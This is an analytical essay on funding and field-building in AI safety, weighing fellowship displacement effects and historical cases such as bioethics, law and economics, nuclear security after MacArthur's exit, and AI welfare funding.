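Bergal thinks field-building is massively underrated. She began at Coefficient in 2021 by dividing her time between technical research grants and capacity-building. She moved entirely to capacity-building because she thought that team was having several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. The opportunities in technical research look much better to her now. Even so, she argues that many of the people whom large safety organisations are currently hiring would achieve more by founding or joining a field-building organisation. (Her team gave away more than $150M in 2025, so she is arguing for her own line of work.)

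Some prominent researchers broadly agree. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, also calls the work underrated and says researchers should spend more of their time on it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks MATS is at least competitive with it as a way to increase technical safety research. But he doesn't know how many of the people Bergal has in mind could found a good organisation.

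The objection is that the field already has more trainees than it can employ or supervise. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) notes that fellowships, courses and projects attract far more applicants than they can take. One reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* says that organisations can be selective enough to appoint only the top 1% of applicants, and suggests that they recruit jointly or share lists of vetted candidates. BlueDot nevertheless calls talent the bottleneck. Both claims can be true if the field has many beginners but too few people with the experience to lead a team.

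Suppose safety organisations have 100 junior openings this year and 300 candidates who could fill them. If a fellowship trains 20 more, the organisations still hire 100 people. The fellowship may report that all 20 found jobs, but 20 other candidates would have filled those jobs without it. If its fellows are 10% more productive than the people they displaced, the field has gained the equivalent of two researchers. In the 60% row above, if half of the added researcher-years come from jobs that someone else would have filled, the cost per added year doubles to about $116,000. If all of them come from such jobs, the fellowship adds no researcher-years.

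The benefits that MATS alumni report suggest that some displacement occurs. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. New skills make someone more useful to the field, but a reference mainly helps them get a job ahead of another candidate. A reference also has some value in helping employers avoid bad hires. MATS warns that respondents were unusually engaged and successful, so the survey probably overstates the programme's benefits.

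Alumni who found organisations are the best answer to the objection, because they create jobs. MATS says its alumni have started more than 30 initiatives, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Assuming an average of ten employees each, these would provide 300 jobs, while MATS alumni themselves hold about 400 in the field. But many of the salaries come from philanthropists who might have funded other groups instead. New organisations therefore add most when funders have more money than good projects, because they then compete less with existing organisations for grants.

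The supply of mentors also limits how many people these programmes can train. MATS has about 100 mentors for each cohort of 120. If each gave four hours a week for twelve weeks, the total would be 4,800 hours, or 2.4 years of senior researchers' time. That is small compared with the gains in the table, even if a senior researcher's year is worth ten of a beginner's. Finding another hundred good mentors is harder than justifying the time they would spend.

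The programmes have started to train people for roles other than research. A reader of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* says that huge numbers of people have valuable skills outside technical research but no idea how to contribute. MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and now also offers residencies of 6 to 24 months to researchers with ambitious projects. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, plans to adapt its training to careers beyond research and policy.

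Displacement has probably become less common as budgets have grown. Funders expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, which should pay for many more junior jobs. But those juniors will need managers, and a twelve-week fellowship can't prepare a beginner to manage them.

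## What happened when foundations set out to build a field?

Besides training people, foundations have paid for professorships, research centres, journals and lawsuits, and some of the fields they backed are now old enough to judge the results. Open Philanthropy reviewed this history when AI safety was still tiny. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at eight fields and movements, chosen partly because they resembled research on AI risk in mid-2016. He concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work. But in most of the cases that grew, outside events also favoured growth.

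### Bioethics

American doctors once handled medical ethics largely by themselves. From the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions they hadn't faced before. There were also scandals, such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated. The medical profession mostly saw ethical analysis as a distraction from medicine, so theologians and philosophers took it up and began to call themselves bioethicists.

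Foundations gave bioethicists somewhere to work. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the first money for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, ran workshops and started the field's leading journal. Its founders had expected four or five staff and a budget below $500,000 a year, but by the end of the 1970s it had 15 staff and a budget of nearly $1M. The Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35M for a second institute, at Georgetown University. Six months after announcing the grant, the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation (1972) reported that the institute was in full operation, though its new building was still years away. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

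Muehlhauser puts the total cost at $10–20M from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks this money likely played a major role in transforming medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a medical ethics course. By 1984, 84% did. Many of these courses adopted a textbook by two scholars at the Kennedy Institute, since medical schools had never created a market for competing textbooks.

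Government drove much of the growth of bioethics. Courts and official commissions needed experts on medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, and bioethicists were available. In a 1983 survey of larger American hospitals, 4.3% had an ethics committee. Two years later, after a presidential commission had published a model law for setting up such committees, 60% of hospitals had one. In 1988 the body that accredits hospitals began to require an ethics committee or something similar. The money that hospitals and medical schools spent as a result counts as later spending by others, but the foundations caused it only to the extent that the rules depended on having bioethicists to help write them.

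Baker's history *Before Bioethics* (2013), which Muehlhauser finds the most convincing, offers a rough comparison with Europe, which had the same new technology. Doctors' organisations in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained minor figures. If Baker is right, the same grants might have achieved little in Britain. His comparison also suggests that someone in America would eventually have dealt with these questions anyway, so the grants may have influenced who did it more than whether anyone did. People still dispute whether bioethicists have done it better than doctors would have.

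Histories of bioethics disagree about what would have happened without the money. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, in *Observing Bioethics* (2008), think it highly likely that the field would have failed to develop without private and federal grants. Muehlhauser's impression is that it would have grown much more slowly, though he says this is hard to know. The foundations share the credit with the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that was a major early supporter.

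Bioethics outlasted the support of its first funders. Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the Hastings Center, recalled that none of the large national foundations that supported it in the 1970s kept up regular grants for bioethics after the 1980s. By then other institutions were paying. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers* reports that dozens of centres opened over the thirty years after the first two, almost all of them in universities. Bioethics Today's *They Came Around...to Giving a Contract to Georgetown's Kennedy Institute* reports that the federal government later gave the institute an $8M contract for its library. That contract is nearly six times the original Kennedy grant, but it doesn't establish a multiplier of six, because the government might have paid another library to do the same work.

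### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, for instance how a liability rule changes people's behaviour. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, where the Volker Fund, a conservative foundation, paid to bring in one of its founders. Henry Manne, the field's most effective organiser, ran several-week economics courses for law professors and another programme for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended it, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. Manne also ran a fellowship, with money from the John M. Olin Foundation, that supported economics students through a law degree. Of its 33 fellows, 16 took academic posts, mostly in law schools.

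Some of these fellows might have pursued the same careers without the fellowship, as might some alumni of AI safety fellowships. Judges can also enjoy an economics course without changing how they rule.

In the early 1980s the Olin Foundation, impressed by Manne's research centre in Miami, began funding similar programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more followed between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45M to law and economics from 1985 to 1989. The main source for this account is a 2008 history by the political scientist Steven Teles, who calls law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years.

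Olin paid for the later law school programmes as well as the early ones, so although rivalry between the schools looks like a clear case of crowding in, Olin's multiplier depends on how much the universities themselves spent on professors and courses in law and economics. Muehlhauser gives no total for that spending.

Law and economics was also unusually rewarding to work on. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered that it was easy to do great work because hardly anyone had applied basic economics to most areas of law. He said that a leading journal sometimes accepted an article four days after he had the idea for it. Young academics therefore had good career reasons to enter the field even without a grant. Most new fields don't offer such quick rewards, so Olin's money may have had more effect here than it would elsewhere.

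Other conservative legal projects received money in the same period and did much worse. In the 1970s, donors spent millions on law firms to fight for conservative principles in court. The firms were organised by region and relied on local businessmen, who tended to drop those principles when state intervention suited their companies. In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz criticised nearly the whole effort and recommended specialising by issue, depending less on business and competing with liberals in the universities. Several foundations changed course. By the 1990s they were backing the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, along with a second generation of law firms that brought and sometimes won important Supreme Court cases.

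Many of the donors and aims stayed the same between the first and second generations of firms while the results improved, which suggests that the choice of what to fund can matter as much as the amount. But the second generation also argued before more conservative judges, so the new strategy can't explain all of the improvement.

Both projects belonged to a wider movement, neoliberalism, which revived free-market ideas from the 1930s onwards. The economist Friedrich Hayek persuaded its donors to invest for decades in academics and writers instead of chasing quick political wins. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and discredited the prevailing economic policies, the neoliberals had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for their success may be that their policies favoured large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. Causes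 that mainly benefit the general public, as AI safety is meant to, can't count on the same source of later funding.

### Geriatrics

By the early 1980s, geriatrics, the medicine of old age, had journals, textbooks and professional societies in the United States, but it was still small for a country with a very large generation heading towards retirement. The John A. Hartford Foundation withdrew from most of its other work to concentrate on geriatrics. By 2012, it had made 560 grants worth $451M for research centres, doctoral students, new courses and the retraining of doctors, nurses and social workers. Its grantees also worked to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, which gave every medical school a reason to teach the subject.

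Hartford spent over twenty times as much as the early funders of bioethics, or several times as much after adjusting for inflation. This is probably in large part because geriatrics needed a workforce to look after millions of old people, while a few dozen scholars could write the textbooks and advise the commissions that reshaped medical ethics. Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without Hartford, but he also reports that some of its projects had disappointing results and that it's hard to judge how efficiently it spent the money. The ageing population would have created demand for geriatrics anyway, and the federal Veterans Administration may have done more for the field than Hartford did.

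### Molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation's molecular biology programme is among the most admired examples of field-building, though historians have long argued about what it achieved. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took over the foundation's natural sciences division in 1932 and directed its money towards biologists who used the methods of physics and chemistry. By 1938 he was calling this work "molecular biology", a term few others used then. The research the foundation supported included Swedish work on the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them at high speed, and electrophoresis, which separates them with an electric field.

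The Rockefeller Foundation funded many of the scientists who later won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology, which admirers take as evidence of Weaver's foresight. But in a 1982 article, the historian Pnina Abir-Am argued that the programme had much less influence on the field's central ideas than its reputation suggests, because the foundation preferred to import techniques from the physical sciences and passed over some of the biologists with the most original plans. Several historians replied in the same journal two years later. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay again gave the foundation a large role in shaping the field, but linked its choices to its officers' hopes of managing human behaviour through science.

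The dispute is partly about what counts as building a field. Weaver's grants clearly paid for laboratory instruments and gave scattered researchers a common label. It's much harder to show that the grants led to the discovery of how genes work, because a foundation that supports a large share of the promising scientists in an area will have supported most of the eventual prizewinners, whether or not its money led to their discoveries.

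### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It has had organised supporters since the 1960s, but companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time of Muehlhauser's study. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler began to promote in the 1980s, is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Philanthropists did a lot to sustain both fields, but neither has grown much.

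The obvious explanation is that the central claims may be wrong, or at least far beyond present technology. Muehlhauser accepts that this could be the full explanation. But he also noticed that advocates of both ideas sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and dismissed the established sciences closest to their own. Scientists in those fields then tried to keep them out. Mike Darwin, who is a cryonicist and so not a neutral source, says that specialists in the biology of freezing barred cryonicists from their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

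Nanotechnology eventually attracted a lot of public money. In 2003 the American government allocated $3.7 billion to research at the molecular scale, but earmarked none of it for Drexler's machines. Most went to chemists and materials scientists working on more feasible projects. Early enthusiasm for Drexler's vision may have helped popularise the word "nanotechnology". If so, his supporters' money drew funding to a neighbouring field. Measuring the multiplier by adding up grants with "nanotechnology" in the title would greatly overstate it.

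AI safety had a similar start. Popular writing reached many of its future researchers before the field had much technical work to offer. The AI researcher David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off work on AI alignment as "very fringe". The field grew anyway, so hostility from neighbouring fields is a handicap that a new field can survive, at least if it can employ people outside the universities and events make its claims look more plausible over time.

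### Environmentalism

American environmentalism grew quickly with much less direction from large funders. In Gallup polls, the share of people who said the government should pay more attention to reducing pollution rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. The first Earth Day, in 1970, drew a reported 20 million people to about 12,000 local events. Muehlhauser couldn't trace the origin of the 20 million figure, but thinks the day was enormous even if the true number was a third of that. Major philanthropists helped with a negligible portion of the events.

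Christopher Bosso's *Environment, Inc.* (2005) credits foundations with critical seed money for virtually every environmental group that started in the 1960s and early 1970s. The Ford Foundation, for example, funded the beginnings of the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund. The largest groups now get most of their support from individuals and small donors. If early grants had a high multiplier, we would expect this pattern of modest grants followed by decades of donations from other people.

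But established groups grew just as fast over the same years. The Sierra Club, already one of the five largest environmental organisations in 1950, grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. This suggests that the public was ready to join environmental groups, and that new ones might have found members even without Ford's grants. The grants probably had more effect on what kinds of organisation there were. Ford helped to start groups that specialised in lawsuits, and these became far more useful after a 1969 law required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. The main environmental organisations had almost nothing to do with that law and didn't at first see its importance.

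The American animal welfare movement has also relied mostly on small donors. When Open Philanthropy asked about 40 of the movement's current leaders what had first drawn them in, more than half mentioned Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). A single book can apparently do more for recruitment than many training programmes. But like the surveys of AI safety staff, this survey left out people who read the book and did not get involved.

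### How long it takes

Muehlhauser's cases are too different to give a typical timescale. In *Investigating how technology-focused academic fields become self-sustaining* (2021), Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to find one by comparing ten academic fields, each aimed at developing a technology. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract the money and expertise it needed "without reliance on a particular small group of people or funding sources". They also recorded, for each year, which of 29 conditions held, such as whether the field had early prototypes or a prestigious advocate.

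Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. They took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from the first deliberate work on the technology, a median of 18 years. The other two were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. The average time is 23.5 years for the eight that succeeded, but the estimate rises to 31 years when the other two are included.

Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, explain how they chose each date.

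| Field | Self-sustaining from | Event that settled the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having fusion programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought its researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers built the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest, two years after an algorithm with implications for security |
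| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* described the first working examples |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Several groups were active and a large US programme began |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid dangerous inflammation |
| Meat grown from cells | 2013 | A public event unveiled a prototype burger |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Not by 2021 | – |
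| Engineered negligible senescence (a programme to repair the damage of ageing) | Not by 2021 | – |

Technical results or demonstrations determined half of the eight dates. In quantum computing, a discovery attracted the funding. In genetic circuits, funding helped produce the results. An American military research agency began funding the area in 1997, and government money brought together the scientists who later wrote the two papers.

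Before becoming self-sustaining, all eight successful fields had at least $1M a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders willing to accept failure, sometimes for more than ten years. But the two unsuccessful fields also had such funding for a decade or more, so Snodin concludes that it isn't enough alone. The data don't show that it's necessary either, because any field that can support itself as a mature research area will almost by definition have such funding. Unlike the rest, the two unsuccessful fields had no early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists.

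AI safety passed the $1M mark by 2015, but eleven years later it probably still wouldn't meet the definition, because it depends so heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. It would survive in some form without their funding, since governments and companies now fund some of the work. The comparison is loose because AI safety aims to make a technology safe rather than develop one.

In a much larger survey, *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of more than 350 scientific fields and finds that each depended on a new method or tool, such as a better microscope or a statistical technique. Krauss explicitly rules out more funding as the common link. Funding can still matter, because somebody has to pay for the tools. Weaver, for example, supported electrophoresis, which is one of Krauss's examples. Krauss started from fields that exist, so he could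 not count the new tools that never produced a field.

### The missing failures

Almost all of this evidence is biased towards successes, because people write histories of fields that succeeded. Muehlhauser picked his cases partly by the quality of the available histories, and started from collections of notable achievements in philanthropy. If a foundation spent $5M on a field in 1975 and nothing came of it, the only records are probably a few annual reports.

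Suppose foundations try to build 100 fields and 30 grow, while 25 of 100 similar fields grow without foundation support. The grants then caused about five of the 30 successes. Yet a historian who studied only those 30 would find a foundation at the start of every one, along with fellowships, conferences and founders who sincerely say they couldn't have done it without the money. Estimating the effect of the grants requires data on the 70 funded fields that didn't grow and the 100 unfunded ones, and statistical corrections can do little until someone collects it.

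The few failures on record are a poor substitute. Muehlhauser has two, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Snodin and Kinniment also have two, but one is atomically precise manufacturing, which is another name for molecular nanotechnology, so the studies cover only three separate failures. All three are extremely ambitious ideas that are well known among futurists, and Snodin suspects that he and Kinniment thought of theirs because of the circles they moved in. Both studies find that opposition from scientists goes with failure, but this partly counts the same case twice, and scientists may have opposed these ideas because they were unlikely to work.

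Judgements about what would have happened otherwise are weaker still. Muehlhauser calls his conclusions impressions, and after a fairly thorough look at bioethics he worked much faster, aiming to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, relying largely on Wikipedia and web searches. The same person recorded a field's conditions and decided when it had become self-sustaining, and might easily have favoured a year in which several conditions changed at once. Participants also wrote some of the histories. The Hastings Center's *Who We Are* describes the center as critical to establishing bioethics, which is probably true, but one would expect the center to say so.

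### What the growing fields had in common

The cases are better evidence of the conditions under which fields grew than of how much growth the grants caused. In each of Muehlhauser's clearest foundation-led successes, the established profession had neglected a subject. Doctors paid little attention to ethics, American medicine had too few specialists in old age, and law professors had hardly used economics. Newcomers could do useful work on these subjects without first overcoming opposition. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology met opposition from neighbouring fields and failed to gain recognition.

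Demand for the work usually rose for reasons that had little to do with the funders. Transplants and scandals made bioethics urgent, an ageing population did the same for geriatrics, and the economic troubles of the 1970s made people more receptive to free-market economists. Funders can therefore claim less credit for the growth. But rising demand can also make early funding more valuable, because the people who are ready when it arrives may shape a subject for decades. Bioethicists in the 1970s, for example, wrote the textbooks because they were already working on the subject.

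Fields also lasted when someone other than the first funder took over paying salaries. Hospitals and medical schools did this for bioethics, and members did it for environmental groups. Hartford's work on licensing exams is perhaps the most deliberate attempt to make this happen. Adding a question to an exam costs a foundation very little, and every medical school then has to pay someone to teach the material.

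## What happened in neighbouring causes when funders arrived or left?

When the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security at the end of 2023, other philanthropists seem to have been on course to replace only half to two thirds of its money. This is the clearest case of a funder leaving among the causes closest to AI safety. In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, decided not to fund research on AI welfare (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). That field kept growing, but Good Ventures had hardly begun to support it. Biosecurity, alternative proteins and solar geoengineering have mostly gained funders, largely for reasons that early donors didn't control.

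### What a departure can show

Suppose a field receives $10M a year, $4M from one foundation and $6M from other donors. If the foundation leaves, the other donors can respond in several ways.

| Others' giving afterwards | Field's total | What the foundation's $4M had been doing | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | $10M | Taking the place of other donors' money | −1 |
| $6M | $6M | Paying for $4M of work | 0 |
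| $4M | $4M | Paying for $4M of work and attracting another $2M | 0.5 |

If early money has started a field that now sustains itself, the other donors' $6M should continue after the foundation leaves. Ideally, the foundation's share would also be small enough by then that its exit does little harm. If its share is still large and nobody replaces it, the foundation was mainly paying for activity.

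A funder's departure shows how much the field depended on its money at the end, but a field-builder usually wants to know whether its early grants brought in other money. The $6M might exist only because the foundation's first grants attracted it decades ago, or it might have come anyway. In both cases, it would still be there after the foundation left.

If a foundation leaves because a field looks hopeless, other donors may have come to the same view and could give less for that reason alone. If it leaves because it has run short of money or staff time, its exit is closer to a natural experiment on how its funding affects other donors' giving.

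### Nuclear security

MacArthur, a large American foundation, began funding international security in 1984. Its page *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* reports nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550M, for work such as policy research, fellowships and media coverage of nuclear issues. Another page, *Nuclear Challenges*, lists $460M over three decades, $100M between 2015 and 2020, and a final $30M. These three sums total $590M, so the two pages probably define the programme differently or count some grants twice.

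The $100M was for a "big bet", MacArthur's name for a large programme with a time limit. In February 2021, the foundation announced that it would end the programme. It could not see a way to achieve the programme's ambitious goals in the time available, as its *Hard choices and inspiring creativity* explains. It then made 42 final grants worth just over $30M, according to its *Nuclear Challenges capstone’s final grantees*. The last grant came in 2022, and MacArthur left the field at the end of 2023.

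The MacArthur Foundation gave grantees nearly three years' notice and used part of its final money to support core organisations while they looked for other funders. It also planned to invite new donors into the field, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. A field that had become self-sustaining should have coped well with a departure this gentle.

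But nuclear security still depended heavily on MacArthur, which estimated that it provided around 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. After almost 40 years, all other philanthropists together were giving about $1.20 for every dollar from MacArthur (55 ÷ 45). Even if MacArthur had caused all their grants, it was attracting no more than about $1.20 from them for each dollar it gave each year. This ratio excludes any influence MacArthur's grantees had on the budgets of governments, which spend far more on nuclear security than foundations do.

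The best estimate of how much of MacArthur's funding other funders would replace comes from Alexandra Toma, who ran a network of peace and security funders. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected a gap of about $5M a year after 2023, allowing for new funders such as Longview, the donor adviser. MacArthur had given an average of about $17M a year during its big bet and $10M a year during the wind-down, so other funders would be replacing about 70% of the first figure or half of the second.

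Both percentages may be too high. Toma made her forecast in June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed and removed a large potential funder of work on catastrophic risks. She also argued that large grants over several years give organisations room to try new approaches, which small, restricted grants don't. The field could therefore lose some of that room if several small grants replaced one large one, even if the totals matched.

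Grantees described serious problems soon after the departure. MacArthur was closing four big bets within a few years, and Inside Philanthropy asked several grantees about the effects for its article *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. They were grateful for MacArthur's help, including in finding other money, but thought nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties because its base was so small.

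Longview has probably done more than anyone to bring in new donors. It runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy and had four grantmakers working on the subject by the end of 2025. That year it helped launch a $10M consortium to revitalise nuclear philanthropy. If all $10M was new money, it would cover two years of the gap that Toma forecast.

MacArthur's departure may have attracted some of the new money. Longview looks for problems that other donors neglect, and nuclear security became more neglected when its largest funder left. If the departure did attract money, MacArthur's funding had been crowding out a little of what later replaced it. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is another likely explanation, because it made nuclear war a more immediate worry.

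The MacArthur Foundation later published an evaluation of its farewell grants, which found some notable successes even though the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment". Work continued during the wind-down, but MacArthur was still paying for much of it, so the evaluation can't show whether organisations could manage without the foundation.

Nuclear security lies between the first two rows of the table. Funding from other donors seems to have grown, but by less than MacArthur withdrew. The field fairly clearly couldn't fully replace its main funder, but the size of the loss is much less certain because it is based on a forecast. MacArthur's reason for leaving also weakens the test, since other donors could just as easily have concluded that progress on nuclear weapons had stalled.

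### Biosecurity

Philanthropic spending on biosecurity, the protection of people from dangerous pathogens, has always been small compared with government spending. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a programme on bioterrorism in 2000. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and federal spending on biodefence soon rose from less than $1 billion a year to several billion. The anthrax letters explain this increase much better than Sloan's grants do, even though dividing the increase by those grants would give a very high gross ratio.

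Sloan left the area about a decade after entering it. Public spending continued, as one would expect if Sloan had not caused it, so the departure mattered mainly to independent policy institutes. Open Philanthropy began funding the area in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 it gave $16M to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Sloan had supported in its early years. The centre had survived the gap between its two main philanthropic funders, but it may have been stronger than most institutes, and one institute's survival is little evidence about the others.

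COVID-19 was a far larger shock than the anthrax letters, and governments spent enormous sums on vaccines and treatment. They were less willing to pay for prevention. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress declined to fund most of it. Early philanthropy may have been useful in 2020 because it had already paid people to think about pandemics, but even a pandemic didn't make governments take over all the work philanthropists wanted done.

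Public biodefence therefore continues for reasons that have little to do with foundations. Work to prevent the very worst pandemics, the smaller area that philanthropists care about most, still seems to depend on their funding, especially Coefficient Giving's. The first conclusion is fairly firm, but the second is less so because public budgets rarely separate the worst pandemics from ordinary ones.

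### Alternative proteins

Alternative proteins replace meat, eggs and dairy with products made from plants, microbes or cultured animal cells. In 2019 the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes them, gave about $3M to 14 projects in its first round of research grants. Later public funding included $10M that the US Department of Agriculture gave to Tufts University in 2021 for research on cultured meat, and a £15M research centre for alternative proteins that Britain announced in 2024.

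Public grants like these may be only partly a result of earlier charitable grants. New Harvest, another non-profit, had supported doctoral students in the Tufts laboratory for years, which probably helped the laboratory become a strong candidate. But its head, David Kaplan, was already a leading tissue engineer. And if the Department of Agriculture had already set aside the $10M for agricultural research, the charities may only have moved it towards cultured meat.

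This field also lost most of its private investment. By the Good Food Institute's count, private investment in alternative protein companies fell from a peak of about $5 billion in 2021 to about $1 billion a year by 2024. Sales had disappointed, and higher interest rates had made investors more cautious. Many companies shrank or closed. Public research programmes didn't collapse, and some, like the British centre, opened during the slump.

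Investment in the companies mostly paid for activity, which fell when the investors left. Public research looks more independent of those investors so far. That is moderately good evidence that the research would also survive losing its early donors, but it doesn't show that those donors created it. Governments have their own reasons to fund the subject, including food security and lower emissions from farming.

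### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, for example by adding fine particles to the upper atmosphere. From 2007, Bill Gates paid for a small research fund that the scientists David Keith and Ken Caldeira ran. Private donors later supported a programme at Harvard that Keith helped to lead. Its best-known project, a balloon experiment, faced years of opposition, and Harvard ended it in 2024 before it had released any particles.

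The public money that followed came from ARIA, the British research agency that also funds AI safety. In 2025 ARIA announced the projects in a programme of about £57M, which is probably more than the Gates fund and the Harvard programme had spent combined. Some of the projects include small outdoor experiments.

Early donors may have helped by keeping a few scientists in geoengineering while it was unpopular, until governments became interested. But British research councils had already paid for a geoengineering project called SPICE around 2010, so public funders in Britain didn't need private donors to point them to the subject. Rising temperatures and slow progress on emissions are also enough to explain why an agency that looks for risky projects would choose geoengineering.

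The newest private money is meant to earn a profit. In October 2025 Stardust, a company that hopes to sell geoengineering technology to governments, raised $60M from investors. A simple count of later funding would include this money, but the early donors might consider it harmful, because some of the scientists they supported think companies shouldn't develop the technology for profit.

It is too early to call solar geoengineering self-sustaining, because the field hasn't yet had to do without a major funder. If ARIA's programme ended and no other government replaced its funding, the field could easily shrink to its earlier size.

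### AI welfare

AI welfare is the closest of the five cases to a neglected subfield of AI safety. *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, published by 80,000 Hours, reports that in early 2024 perhaps a few dozen people were working on the most important questions. 80,000 Hours knew of little dedicated funding and few, if any, major funders. Eleos AI, a research non-profit in the field that launched in October 2024, had an income of about $762,000 that year and spent about $300,000, according to a copy of its tax filing published by Siviq.

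The largest known early gift was a $6M endowment for the Mind, Ethics, and Policy programme at New York University. The programme announced it on 31 May 2024, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an EA Forum page on the funder now called Macroscopic. If the university spends 4–5% of the endowment each year, the programme will receive $240,000–300,000 a year indefinitely, without depending on any donor's continued interest. That is about as much as Eleos spent in 2024.

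Two weeks later, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. By default, it would also stop adding new causes in the near term. It said that working on so many causes had "stretched us too thin" and that each one took up its leaders' time. It accepted that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded, and hoped that other donors would fund some of them.

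For AI welfare, the decision mostly removed money that people had hoped for. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or moral status) as a new area, but Good Ventures, which provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, chose not to fund it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, believed this had cost it significant funding for work on digital sentience. But total spending on AI welfare couldn't fall far, because Good Ventures had provided little of it.

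Work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects, is a better test of the same announcement's effect. Good Ventures had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work on these animals over the previous 18 months. Within months of the announcement, the Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, agreed to sustain the insect welfare work through 2026, but Rethink Priorities' other invertebrate projects and wild animal work still lacked secure funding. Other donors replaced part of the money, as in nuclear security.

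This is a somewhat cleaner test than MacArthur's departure, because Good Ventures said its decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. But it also wanted to concentrate on strategies in which its leaders felt "more bought in", so their view of each area must have influenced what they dropped.

#### Who came next

In May 2025, Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund launched the Digital Sentience Consortium. Its call, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, offered research fellowships, support for people changing careers, and project grants. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* describes the call as the first large one specifically for this field.

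When the consortium's round closed, Longview still had about $2.5M of vetted, ready-to-start projects that were unfunded, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund*. Longview nevertheless called talent the field's main bottleneck. This is compatible with a shortage of money, because many of the opportunities it wants to fund would train people or help them move into the field.

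Longview Philanthropy opened another call in 2026, which closed in July. Its *Request for Proposals* offered typical project grants of $50,000 to $2M, with fellowships for researchers and people changing careers. It mentions several new routes into the field, including a fellowship at Cambridge and projects at MATS. None of this shows the field's total funding. Manifund notes that Longview's private fund for digital minds no longer has a live web page, and Longview doesn't publish how much it has given through the fund.

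It is also hard to tell whether the number of people has grown. 80,000 Hours estimated a few dozen in early 2024, and the consortium's call in May 2025 also gave a few dozen working full time. Both estimates would be right if the field had grown from 25 people to 50, or if it had not grown at all.

The new money came from funders who already knew the field. Macroscopic had supported the New York University programme before Good Ventures' announcement, and Longview already advised donors on risks from AI. These funders may have given more because Good Ventures stayed out, which would be a small case of crowding out in reverse, or they may have planned to expand anyway.

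Macroscopic has also had more money to give. The EA Forum page on Macroscopic lists investments in Anthropic's early Series A and Series B funding rounds, and Anthropic's value has since risen enormously. Macroscopic's larger budget for 2026 is probably due much more to that increase than to early grants for AI welfare.

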